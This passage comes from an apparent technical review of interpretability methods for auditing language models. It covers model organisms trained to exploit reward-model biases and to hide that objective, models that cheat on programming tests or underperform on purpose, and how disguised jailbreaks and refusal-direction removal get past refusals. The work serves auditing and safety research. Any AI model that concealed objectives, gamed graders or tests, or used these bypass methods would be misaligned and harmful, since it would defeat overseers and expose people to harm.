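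Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a CLT that matched GPT-2's next token 59% of the time. The CLT had relevant features, but several of them didn't make the comparison. One of the most influential promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even after 1790. Another was active only for starting years from 1706 to 1714. Others responded to whether the year was odd or even, which has no obvious use in the task.

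It isn't clear how much of this is due to the CLT. Goodfire built the graph from a single prompt, which favours features suited to 1711, while the earlier study combined many prompts. Goodfire also measured each feature's direct contribution to each possible answer but didn't test the features by intervention. Narrow features may add up to the same comparison that the neurons make. Still, someone who read only the graph might describe the model as a collection of rules of thumb and miss the general rule.

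Addition shows a similar mismatch. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs instead show lookup features for particular combinations of digits. According to Lindsey and colleagues, transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures like this because training rewards them for preserving information but not shape. A graph made of lookup features could correctly predict most interventions on one sum and still mislead readers about how the model adds in general.

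### What the graph leaves out

Attribution graphs and the usual interventions both hold attention fixed, so neither can reveal a mechanism that works by changing where the network attends. A graph can therefore omit the decisive step even when its edges pass every test described so far.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers B. The graph attributes the answer to a feature that is active on text after "(B)" and to the letter B itself. It doesn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as the correct year.

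The researchers investigated further and found three features that seem to mark the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. The researchers think the features direct attention to the correct option, and that attention then carries its letter to the answer. Because the graph holds attention fixed, it in effect starts after Haiku has chosen B. An auditor could therefore confirm every edge from "B" to the answer without learning anything about how Haiku chose it.

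An auditor can look for such effects by running an intervention twice, once with attention frozen and once with attention free to change. If the output changes only when attention is free, the effect probably runs through attention.

The graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity helps explain the output. Haiku has "can't answer" features that make it more likely to say it doesn't know. When a question is about someone Haiku recognizes, such as Michael Jordan, features for known people suppress the "can't answer" features and Haiku answers. When the question is about Michael Batkin, an invented person, nothing suppresses them. An explanation of why Haiku made something up about a person it doesn't know would have to include why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

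A standard attribution graph shows only active features, so it has no nodes for inactive ones. The bulk intervention tests also miss them, because switching off a feature that is already at zero changes nothing, and researchers record effects only on features that appear in the graph. Error nodes can leave a similar gap by hiding the origin of a refusal.

A researcher who suspects that a particular inactive feature matters can add it to the graph. Finding such a feature without a prior suspicion is much harder, because a large CLT has tens of millions of inactive features on any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people and looking at features active in at least one of each pair. They also suggest searching for features that are one ablation away from becoming active. Comparing prompts works only if the auditor can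 write the contrasting prompt, which for a hidden objective requires some idea of what the objective is.

### Which interventions a fidelity score covers

The correlation of 0.72 and the cosine of 0.8 are averages over the prompts and interventions that Ameisen and colleagues chose. Other choices would have given different numbers, as the range from 0.6 to 0.8 across their own tests shows. *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a 2026 paper by the biostatistician Amir Asiaee, describes a way to make this dependence explicit and give the result a margin of error.

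An evaluator first declares three things: a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs, a distribution $\Pi$ of interventions, and a score $Y$ between 0 and 1 for each test. The quantity of interest is the average score over all the tests that could have been drawn:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim\mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,]$$

If the tests are interchange interventions and $Y$ is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, $\theta$ is the interchange intervention accuracy. The evaluator runs $n$ tests drawn at random. By a standard result, the observed average then lies within

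$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of $\theta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. At 95% confidence, 20 tests give a margin of ±0.30, and it takes 738 to reach ±0.05.

This margin is valid only if the evaluator fixes $n$ in advance. In practice, researchers check results as they arrive and tend to stop when they like what they see. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are wide enough to remain valid however often someone checks. After 1,000 tests, the simplest version is about twice as wide as the fixed-$n$ margin. A more elaborate version narrows quickly when the scores vary little, and in his experiments it reached the same conclusions with 10 to 30 times fewer tests. The framework also lets an evaluator try several options and keep the best, for example by allowing each of ten patching ranges a 0.5% chance of error instead of 5%.

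Asiaee's main experiment shows how much the answer depends on $\Pi$. He trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and made a reduced version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one hidden layer, those whose activity varied most. Each test was an interchange intervention that copied the values of some of the kept units from a run on one image into a run on another. The only difference between the two conditions was the chance that each unit would be swapped:

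| Chance of swapping each unit | Units swapped on average | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 0.990 |
| 50% | 128 | 0.689 |

With mild swaps, 64 tests were enough to certify a fidelity of at least 0.90, but none of the reduced networks in the experiment could be certified at that level with severe swaps. The choice of score also mattered, but only for severe swaps. In a separate comparison, counting changed answers gave a fidelity of 0.674, while a score based on KL divergence gave 0.578.

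Neither row gives the true fidelity of the reduced network, so an auditor has to decide which interventions best match the claim at issue. If the claim is that a model would behave differently without one particular feature, mild interventions are the closer match. If a developer plans to remove a whole group of features, mild interventions may be poor evidence of what will happen. Comparing the two models' Jacobians, which describe how each model responds to any small change, would avoid the need to sample individual directions but would not show how the models respond to large changes.

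A high average can hide rare failures, so evaluators may want to sample more heavily where they expect failures, then reweight the results to estimate the original average. In Asiaee's tests, this usually took more samples than random sampling, both to certify a good explanation and to reject a bad one. An auditor with a specific concern may do better to declare a separate distribution for it and report that score separately.

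Asiaee tested the framework on reduced networks and on circuits of attention heads in GPT-2 small, but not on transcoders. The GPT-2 circuits complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". He ran the model on a corrupted sentence, restored the activations of the circuit's heads from a normal run, and measured how much of the normal preference for "Mary" returned. A circuit of 13 heads recovered 97% of the preference, and one of only 3 heads recovered 96%.

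Both scores are precise, and both circuits passed certification at 0.95, but these results don't show whether the other ten heads belong in an account of how GPT-2 completes the sentence. Asiaee says his method certifies an estimate of a chosen score and can't establish that a high score means the explanation has captured the network's causal structure.

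## Finding hidden objectives

A replacement model's average accuracy at predicting interventions doesn't determine whether it can lead an auditor to a hidden objective, since that also depends on whether it has a feature for that objective. The most direct way to test whether it helps is to plant an objective in a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to look for it.

### A model trained to exploit its grader

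Samuel Marks and colleagues built the best-known model organism of this kind in 2025. Its objective concerns reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. The language model learns to write responses that score well, and it can learn to do this by exploiting the reward model's flaws instead of becoming more helpful.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the two stages of training. The first stage used text that included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, according to which all reward models share 52 biases, such as biases toward recipes that include chocolate and against advice to see a doctor. The second stage used example responses and reinforcement learning to teach the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

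The model also began to act more often on the other biases, though it received no training on them. For example, reward models supposedly prefer poems followed by a verse about the poem itself, and the model started adding such verses. This suggests that it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models, not just a list of habits.

Four teams then tried to discover the objective, and three succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. The teams' methods included questioning the model, having it write the user's side of a conversation, searching its training data and examining it with sparse autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider access to the training data crucial to earlier successes on this task.

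A team can play such a game only once, because its members then know the answer. Trenton Bricken and colleagues therefore repeated the audit with AI agents. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text without the documents about the fictional study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that autoencoders may work here mainly as a complicated way to search the training data.

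Features could still help an auditor find relevant documents. An auditor who sees a feature active in an ordinary conversation can look up the text that activates it most strongly, whereas a keyword search would require guessing that reward models are involved. But this works only if the autoencoder has the feature, which in these experiments depended on training it on the incriminating text.

### The objective in attribution graphs

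Lindsey and colleagues studied the same model with attribution graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a new CLT with 10 million features on the misaligned model itself. The CLT's training text included the documents about the fictional study, but no conversations between a user and an assistant and none of the examples that taught the model to act on the biases.

On ordinary text, one of the CLT's features was active almost only where the text mentioned the fictional study or its biases. The researchers then tested the feature on 100 short questions and requests. It was active in all 100 when they were formatted as conversations with an assistant. Without the formatting, it was active in only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, which relates to one of the biases. Five other features were also active far more often in the conversations (19% to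 100% of them) than in the unformatted texts (at most 3%).

The researchers concluded that training had made the biases part of the model's Assistant character. This pattern alone is not conclusive, because a CLT that has never seen conversations might activate the wrong features on them. The researchers also traced three biased responses and suppressed the features.

In one of these, the model answered a question about top law schools with a sensible list, then reminded the user to call 9-1-1 after witnessing a crime. It had received no training on this bias. In the graph, features for the conversation format and for AI activated the reward-model features. Together with features about law, these promoted phrases like "by the way", reports to the authorities, and voting, which is the subject of another bias. The researchers sampled 50 continuations from the point where the list ended:

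| | Mentions 9-1-1 | Urges the user to vote |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 42% | 56% |
| Reward-model features suppressed | 6% | 0% |

Suppressing the features also cut the probability of an added verse after a poem from about 48% to 12%.

These large effects on the original network's output support the claim that the features contribute to the biased responses, but they don't establish each step in between. Some of the features are active in every conversation, so suppressing them might disturb the Assistant character in general, which could also make odd endings rarer. A fair control would suppress other features that are always active in conversations and measure how often the same endings appear.

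The third response shows what a graph can add once someone has found the objective. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate", a bias it had been explicitly trained on. The reward-model features contributed only weakly to this answer, less than features for recipes in general, such as ones for herbs. Training had apparently also created a direct habit of mentioning chocolate, so a developer who removed the hidden objective might not remove the habit. Pushing the reward-model features below zero did change the answer to "vegetables", but, as in the other case studies, this is a stronger intervention than switching the features off.

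Lindsey and colleagues already knew the model's hidden objective. They had the list of biases and the documents, so they could recognize a feature for the fictional study, and they chose responses that they knew showed the objective's effects. Their work is good evidence that attribution graphs can help explain a known objective, but it did not test whether someone could discover an unknown one this way.

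### What a dictionary misses after fine-tuning

Both the CLT's training text and the model it imitated affected this result. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn a fixed number of features, called a dictionary, and training allocates these features to whatever reduces the loss most.

Suppose a concept appears on a share $p$ of tokens, where it adds a vector of length $s$ to the activations. With the squared error and the $\lambda$ penalty described earlier, a feature for this concept alone would lower the average loss by

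$$p\left(s - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

provided that $s$ is larger than $\lambda/2$. Take $\lambda = 2$. A strong concept with $s = 5$ that appears on one token in a million lowers the loss by 0.000016. A weak one with $s = 2$ that appears on 1% of tokens lowers it by 0.01, about 600 times as much. If only one feature is left, the weak and common concept will get it. A concept that never appears in the text gives training no reason to learn a feature at all.

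Adding conversations to the text might not have solved the problem for the reward-model concept. The concept was active in every conversation, so a single feature could have represented both it and the conversation format. The documents about the fictional study probably helped because they contain the concept without the format.

A dictionary trained on the model before fine-tuning has a further limitation. Suppose fine-tuning changes an MLP so that, for the same input, it returns $y + \delta$ instead of $y$. The old transcoder still returns $\hat{y}$, its imitation of the old output. Its error is now

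$$(y + \delta) - \hat{y} = (y - \hat{y}) + \delta$$

All of $\delta$, what fine-tuning added at that layer, goes into the error node. An auditor could use the old transcoder to build a graph that is exact on the prompt and still find nothing readable about the new behaviour. Fine-tuning often reuses concepts the model already had, and an old dictionary may then show them active in unusual places, but it can't be relied on to describe a concept the model learned afterwards.

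### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders avoid a fixed dictionary by describing activations in ordinary English. They are the tool to which Šekrst and Geld raised the objection about missing independent checks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of the model under audit. The first, the verbalizer, receives a prompt that asks for a description, with an activation vector $h$ in place of one of the prompt's tokens. It writes a text $z$. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced $h$, and tries to recover $h$ from $z$. Training minimizes

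$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2$$

where AR is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a smaller error earning a higher reward. Nothing in this formula requires readable text, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, and then penalize the verbalizer for drifting away from that style. The finished autoencoders recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

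A natural language autoencoder describes the state at one token and one layer. It doesn't trace a computation, so circuit faithfulness doesn't apply to it.

The researchers audited a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the reward-model objective. They trained the natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on generic text that excluded the documents about the fictional study. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the paper by Marks and colleagues. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model had learned about the reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list the model's odd habits.

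Agents with the natural language autoencoder found this root cause without access to training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to show a habit, such as adding chocolate to a recipe. It then read descriptions of the activations throughout the response and found some that called the behaviour an instance of "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, but none for the concept that connected them.

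Access to the right data could make the natural language autoencoder unnecessary. Agents that could search only the pretraining text often looked for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost at once, and the autoencoder added nothing for them. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse because they spent their time searching there. The autoencoder also did little to help agents find more of the habits. It mainly helped them connect a habit they had already seen to the objective behind it.

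### Where the descriptions get their information

The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the fictional study. It might have used that knowledge to write about reward-model biases, whatever the activation contained. However, when the researchers trained the autoencoder at a later layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, its descriptions often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. If the verbalizer had been relying only on knowledge in its weights, it should have mentioned reward models at either layer.

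The same result makes the audit look less independent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose a layer just before the midpoint because Lindsey and colleagues had located a reward-model feature there. Their other autoencoders used the later layer, and an auditor who followed that practice would have missed the root cause. An auditor with no earlier study to consult would have to train autoencoders at several layers.

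Later work has tried to reduce this dependence. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models trained to hint at a secret word but never say it. For six of the words, an autoencoder trained at layer 24 of Qwen3-8B revealed the secret more reliably when they gave it activations from an earlier layer. A version that reads layers 8 to 35 together did better on these words. They also found longer training could make the descriptions less useful for some tasks even as reconstruction kept improving.

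An auditor must also decide how far to believe the descriptions. They often include false details about the conversation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading them for recurring themes. To test whether reconstruction favours true claims, they deleted single claims from the descriptions. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was noisy. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that all of these claims were about the input text. The test therefore provides no evidence on claims about what the model was doing, which are what matter in an audit.

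A description can also identify an activation precisely without being very informative. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, used descriptions to find the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that simple linear classifiers were better than his method at classifying the same activations.

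Training a new autoencoder for every fine-tuned copy of a model would be expensive and may not be necessary. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that an existing autoencoder still worked on lightly fine-tuned copies, and that reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model they tried. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers trained on four ordinary models to twelve copies, each fine-tuned to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The secret word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of token positions. If positions were independent, an auditor who read the descriptions at 20 of them would have at least a 95% chance of seeing the word. The auditor would still have to notice it among the rest of the text, and an objective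 is harder to recognize than a single word.

### Searching what a shared dictionary leaves out

Activity that a dictionary can't reconstruct is a dead end in an attribution graph. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, make it the place to look. They train one dictionary on four language models at once. For each piece of text, it produces a single set of feature activations $z$, from which a separate linear map for each model reconstructs that model's activations. To audit a fifth model, they leave the dictionary unchanged and fit only a new linear map $D$. The remainder is

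$$r = h - Dz$$

where $h$ is the fifth model's activation. They then train a small sparse autoencoder on $r$. Concepts that the four reference models share with the new one should mostly be in $Dz$, which leaves more room in the small autoencoder for what is peculiar to the new model.

Wu and Che planted three objectives, one at a time, in a Mistral model and a Qwen model: promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, arguing for the ancient theory that planets move in epicycles, and adding praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster to responses. They ranked the features of the remainder by how much more active the features were in responses that showed the objective than in control responses. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in every run on both models.

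The atlas was compared with two other methods on the Mistral model only. The highest-ranked relevant feature came 12th on average in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, and 9th in a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on two models together. Both ranks are still near the top of a list of 4,096 features. The top features of all three methods also distinguished the objective from the controls about equally well. The atlas took far fewer resources to apply to a new model, which may be its greater advantage.

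Wu and Che then combined the six highest-ranked features into one direction and pushed the activations against it while the model wrote. The share of responses that expressed the planted objective, averaged over the objectives and models, fell steeply:

| Strength of the intervention | Share expressing the objective |
|---|---|
| None | 1.000 |
| −14 | 0.588 |
| −15 | 0.050 |
| −16 | 0.000 |

The control responses stayed at 0.000, but they had never expressed the objective, so this figure could not have fallen and is little evidence about side effects. An intervention strong enough to ruin the model's writing would produce the same two results. Wu and Che acknowledge that such interventions can make answers generic, and they treat the test as a diagnostic rather than a fix. The test shows that the direction influences the behaviour, but not that it corresponds only to the objective.

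The ranking also required responses that already showed the objective. An auditor who can collect those has found the behaviour and is looking for its internal cause. Without them, the auditor would have to search a remainder that contains many other features. Even in a Qwen model with no planted objective, Wu and Che found features in the remainder for emergency powers and for suspending the media during unrest. The method could also miss a hidden objective that all four reference models had learned, because the shared dictionary would treat it as normal.

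### Comparing tools on many models

Testing tools on one model organism can't show which works best in general, because a tool may happen to suit that model. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 model organisms from Llama 3.3 70B and planted 14 behaviours across them, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. For each behaviour, they trained some models on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods, the tougher of which also penalized confessions.

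An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and at the end it made ten guesses, of which one had to be right. The table gives some of the success rates over all models:

| Addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turns, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
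| Completing a response the auditor has begun, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Without a helper model to write varied prompts, they did no better than ordinary chat. Honesty steering made auditing worse, partly because the steered models often claimed to have faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed false leads.

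Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. They came from Goodfire's release for the original Llama 3.3, not from the fine-tuned copies being audited, so this result doesn't show how well autoencoders trained on the audited model would work. None of the tools produced attribution graphs, so the benchmark didn't test those either.

The autoencoders did help in one case, a model opposed to AI regulation. The agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 with an autoencoder that showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with a tool that answers questions about activations in English, and in 15 with each of two of the prompting tools. In another case, the autoencoder found relevant features but the agent didn't use them. The model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code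 that returned the expected test results. Features for the format of competitive programming problems were active, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code.

How the researchers planted a behaviour also affected which tools could find it. Plain-text continuation worked especially well on models trained on documents, succeeding in more than 80% of runs, probably because those models could reproduce text similar to the documents. On models trained on example conversations and given the tougher training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

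This matters for any comparison with a real hidden objective, which might have no document behind it. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, so their models may be easier to audit than one whose objective emerged gradually. Prompting tools may also do worse elsewhere. In a separate auditing game on models that deliberately underperformed, the auditors could not identify those models with black-box access alone.

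### Detection without a faithful circuit

None of these successes depended on proof that a tool reproduced the model's causal steps. Agents found the reward-model objective from descriptions of single activations, and prompting alone revealed many of the behaviours in *AuditBench*. Auditors who required such proof before using a tool would have missed several correct findings. This favours the pragmatic view, at least for generating suspicions to test.

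But the auditors had help they wouldn't have with a production model. Even the blind agents knew there was something to find, and the agents in *AuditBench* could make ten guesses. A success rate on planted behaviours also doesn't measure how often the same agent would report a hidden objective in an ordinary model. If hidden objectives are as rare as in the earlier example with three tools, most of the agent's reports could be false alarms.

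Follow-up tests can remove many of the false reports. For the reward-model objective, the fictional study supplied 52 specific biases to check. Auditors would have no such list for an objective that nobody intended a model to acquire.

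## Explaining refusals and their failures

A refusal is easier to audit than a hidden objective because the auditor can see it happen and knows that the developer wanted it. But the auditor can't see why the model refused. To verify a refusal, an auditor has to show that the model refused because it recognized harm in the request and not just an alarming word, and that the same mechanism will act when someone rewords the request.

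### Recognizing harm and declining

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that recognizing harm and refusing are separate events inside a model. The paper studied three open chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In such models, a few formatting tokens after each request mark the end of the user's turn. At the last token of the request itself, the activations clustered mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to make the wrong decision. At the last formatting token, just before the response, they clustered by whether the model was about to refuse.

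The researchers then took harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and added a question about whether the request could cause harm. The models normally answered "No". Pushing the activations in the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them in the refusal direction still gave "No". The refusal result is hard to interpret, because a refusal might also begin with "No". The change to "Certainly" is better evidence that the models represent harm separately from refusal, since a push towards declining wouldn't make a model say "Certainly".

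Removing the formatting tokens cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen 2, even though the requests were just as harmful. So tracing a refusal back to features for declining does little to explain it unless the trace also reaches features that represent the harm.

### The bleach and ammonia refusal

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces a refusal that depends on an inference. Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but not with both, because mixing them creates a toxic gas. Developers trained Haiku to begin refusals with "I apologize", so the researchers traced the graph back from the word "I".

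"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for specific dangers feed into features that are active on many kinds of harmful request, which then lead to the refusal. Switching off key features in Haiku itself bypassed the refusal. This is good evidence that the features matter on the prompt tested, but it doesn't show that a differently worded request would use them.

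To look beyond single prompts, the researchers used the CLT's global weights, which estimate how strongly features affect one another across all text. They found features for particular harms upstream of a general harmful-request feature, and refusal features downstream of it. Many of the features for particular harms are also active outside conversations. The researchers also computed graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when Haiku refused and were strongly connected to one another.

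Like attribution graphs, global weights describe only the CLT, and they contain many connections that play no real part in the computation. One remedy is to keep only connections between features that are often active together, but Ameisen and colleagues note that this would discard connections through which one feature keeps another inactive. Swain and Dutta found in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) that such suppression can affect refusals without appearing in attribution graphs.

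Even with these limits, circuits seem useful for finding which features matter. In tests on a small Gemma 3 model, *CRaFT* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that a feature's influence in the circuit predicted its control over refusal better than its activation strength did.

CLTs trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns about many separate harms in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects them to a general response. If so, a model could have learned about a harm that fine-tuning never connected to that response, and confirming a circuit for bleach and ammonia would not reveal the gap.

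### Why one refusal came late

The same paper examines a jailbreak in which the user hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words and asked how to make one. Haiku spelled out the word, wrote a sentence of instructions and only then refused. It refused immediately when asked directly. In the graph for the direct request, features for bombs combined with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb. Those activated features for dangerous requests, which then triggered the refusal.

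With the disguised request, Haiku had no internal representation of the whole word before writing it. Separate groups of features promoted different letters, and their effects combined only in the output. After Haiku had written the word, features for bombs and for how-to requests were both active, but the features for making a bomb became active only after Haiku had written "To make a bomb".

To test this explanation, the researchers activated one of those features earlier, on the word "BOMB". Features for harmful requests then became active, and Haiku could refuse immediately. Steering with more general bomb features never raised the chance of refusal above 6%. The successful intervention used ten times the feature's later activation, so it shows that the missing step can trigger a refusal, but not how reliably it would at normal strength.

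Haiku kept responding even after it recognized the request. After "To make a bomb", the relevant features were at about 80% of their level in the direct request, but the chance of an immediate refusal was only about 5%. Haiku tended to finish its sentence first. The graph showed that features for new sentences helped promote "However", the word that began the refusal. When the researchers switched off the new-sentence features with attention frozen, Haiku mostly refused directly, without "However". When attention was free to change, Haiku continued to comply, so an important part of the mechanism runs through attention, which the graph leaves out.

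The circuit for the direct request could be entirely correct and still not protect against this prompt, because the disguise kept the circuit's early steps from happening in time.

### The malware request

In the bomb example, enough of the graph was readable to suggest an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues had less success with a malware request written in scrambled letters and irregular capitals. Haiku refused it, and refusal features were active just before it responded. But almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its origin.

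Haiku passed this test behaviourally because it refused. It may have deciphered the words and recognized a request for malware, or it may have reacted to the scrambling or to the few words in plain English. The graph is compatible with all of these explanations, which have very different consequences for safety. If scrambling alone caused the refusal, an attacker could avoid it by disguising the request in a less obviously scrambled way.

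An auditor could test this by scrambling a harmless request in the same way. If Haiku refused that too, the scrambling alone is probably enough to cause a refusal. If it complied, the auditor could try the malware request disguised in other ways. These tests don't need a replacement model, and the auditor would learn more from them than from the graph.

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, studied other jailbreaks on Llama 2. Their replacement model reached 99.2% top-1 agreement with error terms included, so the score doesn't show that the transcoders were accurate. Four of the 30 adversarial prompts succeeded, and switching off the top three features stopped none of them. The researchers conclude that the attacks work through many paths at once, but the result would be the same if the transcoders lacked good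 features for what the attacks did.

### Why unusual inputs are harder to reconstruct

Ameisen and colleagues find the error nodes unsurprising because the malware prompt looks so little like ordinary text. As with rare concepts, training does little to make a CLT learn features for scrambled words, and its failure on them barely raises its average error.

Auditors care most about inputs like these. Developers have usually trained and tested their models on plainly worded harmful requests, so attackers have reason to try inputs that look different.

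In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to measure the effect of unusual inputs. They trained a small model on children's stories without typos, then added typos to the text. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more features were active than on clean text. Unusual inputs also often had a higher reconstruction error, and successful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B stood out on a score that combined this error with the number of active features.

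The extra features could be more misleading than the errors, because a spurious feature has a label and looks like part of an explanation, while an error node is visibly blank. Suresh and colleagues think the model itself infers irrelevant concepts from the damaged text. Alternatively, the autoencoder may lack the right features and combine unrelated ones to approximate the activation. In that case, the graph would contain concepts that the original network never used.

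Changes to a model can cause similar failures. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) rewrote a fact in a model's weights and then traced the edited model with the CLT trained before the edit. On prompts about that fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. Neither changed much on prompts about neighbouring facts, so a check on those prompts would have missed the problem. Training the CLT further on general text didn't fix the problem. Fine-tuning a model to resist a new jailbreak may also change it fairly locally, so an old CLT could fail on the refusals that the auditor wants to verify.

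### One direction or several

An auditor who has confirmed one refusal circuit still needs to know how many other routes lead to a refusal, even if the graph is accurate. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues argued that a single direction in the residual stream controls refusal. Removing it makes models comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes them refuse harmless ones.

Translation is a demanding test of this idea because it changes every word of a request. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that removing a refusal direction computed in one language almost eliminated refusals in others, raising compliance to around 90% or more. This is strong evidence of a shared mechanism. But Gemma 2 9B complied with around 58% of the harmful requests in Yoruba even before the intervention. The shared direction could produce refusals in Yoruba, but most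 of the requests evidently didn't activate it strongly enough.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimization to search for other directions that control refusal. They found cones of them, where a cone contains every combination

$$r = \sum_i \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

of a few perpendicular directions $b_i$, except zero. Perpendicular directions can still affect each other through later layers, so the researchers also looked for directions that don't, and found several. They conclude that refusal has multiple distinct mechanisms. However, a search for directions that can control refusal may also find some that the model doesn't normally use.

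In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories ranged from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. The categories' directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Adding almost any of these directions made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests, though the style of the refusals differed.

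Removing the directions separated the categories more clearly. In Gemma 2, removing the direction for any one category made the model comply with at most 14.1% of the harmful prompts it had refused. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories raised this to 81.1%. The contrast was weaker in Qwen, where removing one category's direction produced 73.5% compliance and removing the mixture's direction produced 87.1%. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found a core of features shared by many categories and others specific to one or a few. Lindsey and colleagues also found that Haiku's refusal features form several loose groups, which is more consistent with these results than with a single refusal direction.

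A shared feature may have little to do with recognizing harm. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared refusals with wrong answers in a small model. It broke the refusal direction into features and found that only one, which writes the refusal's opening token, accounted for the causal effect. A similar feature might take part in every refusal of a harmful request, whatever caused the refusal. Backup features might also let a refusal survive an intervention. Joad and colleagues point out that *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) found refusal features that stay dormant until someone suppresses earlier ones.

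The simplest reading of these results is that most refusals share their last steps but reach them by different routes. If so, an auditor who confirms one circuit would learn a good deal about those last steps, but much less about whether a new wording will activate the features for harm.

To estimate how many rewordings of a request a circuit handles, an auditor could trace a random sample of them. If all 60 rewordings in a sample led to a refusal through the same harm features, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such rewordings work differently. But Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. At that rate, the auditor could confirm the mechanism for only 15 of the 60, and the 5% limit would rise to about 18%. The higher limit also assumes that the 15 are typical, which is doubtful if the most unusual wordings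 are the hardest to trace.

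## Detecting deceptive and unfaithful reasoning

A successful deception is harder to spot than a refusal because it looks like an honest answer. A written chain of thought may not help, because its steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. Auditors therefore look inside the network for any of three things.

Unfaithful reasoning is a mismatch between the steps a model writes and the computation behind its answer. A known falsehood is a statement that contradicts what the model represents as true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve something.

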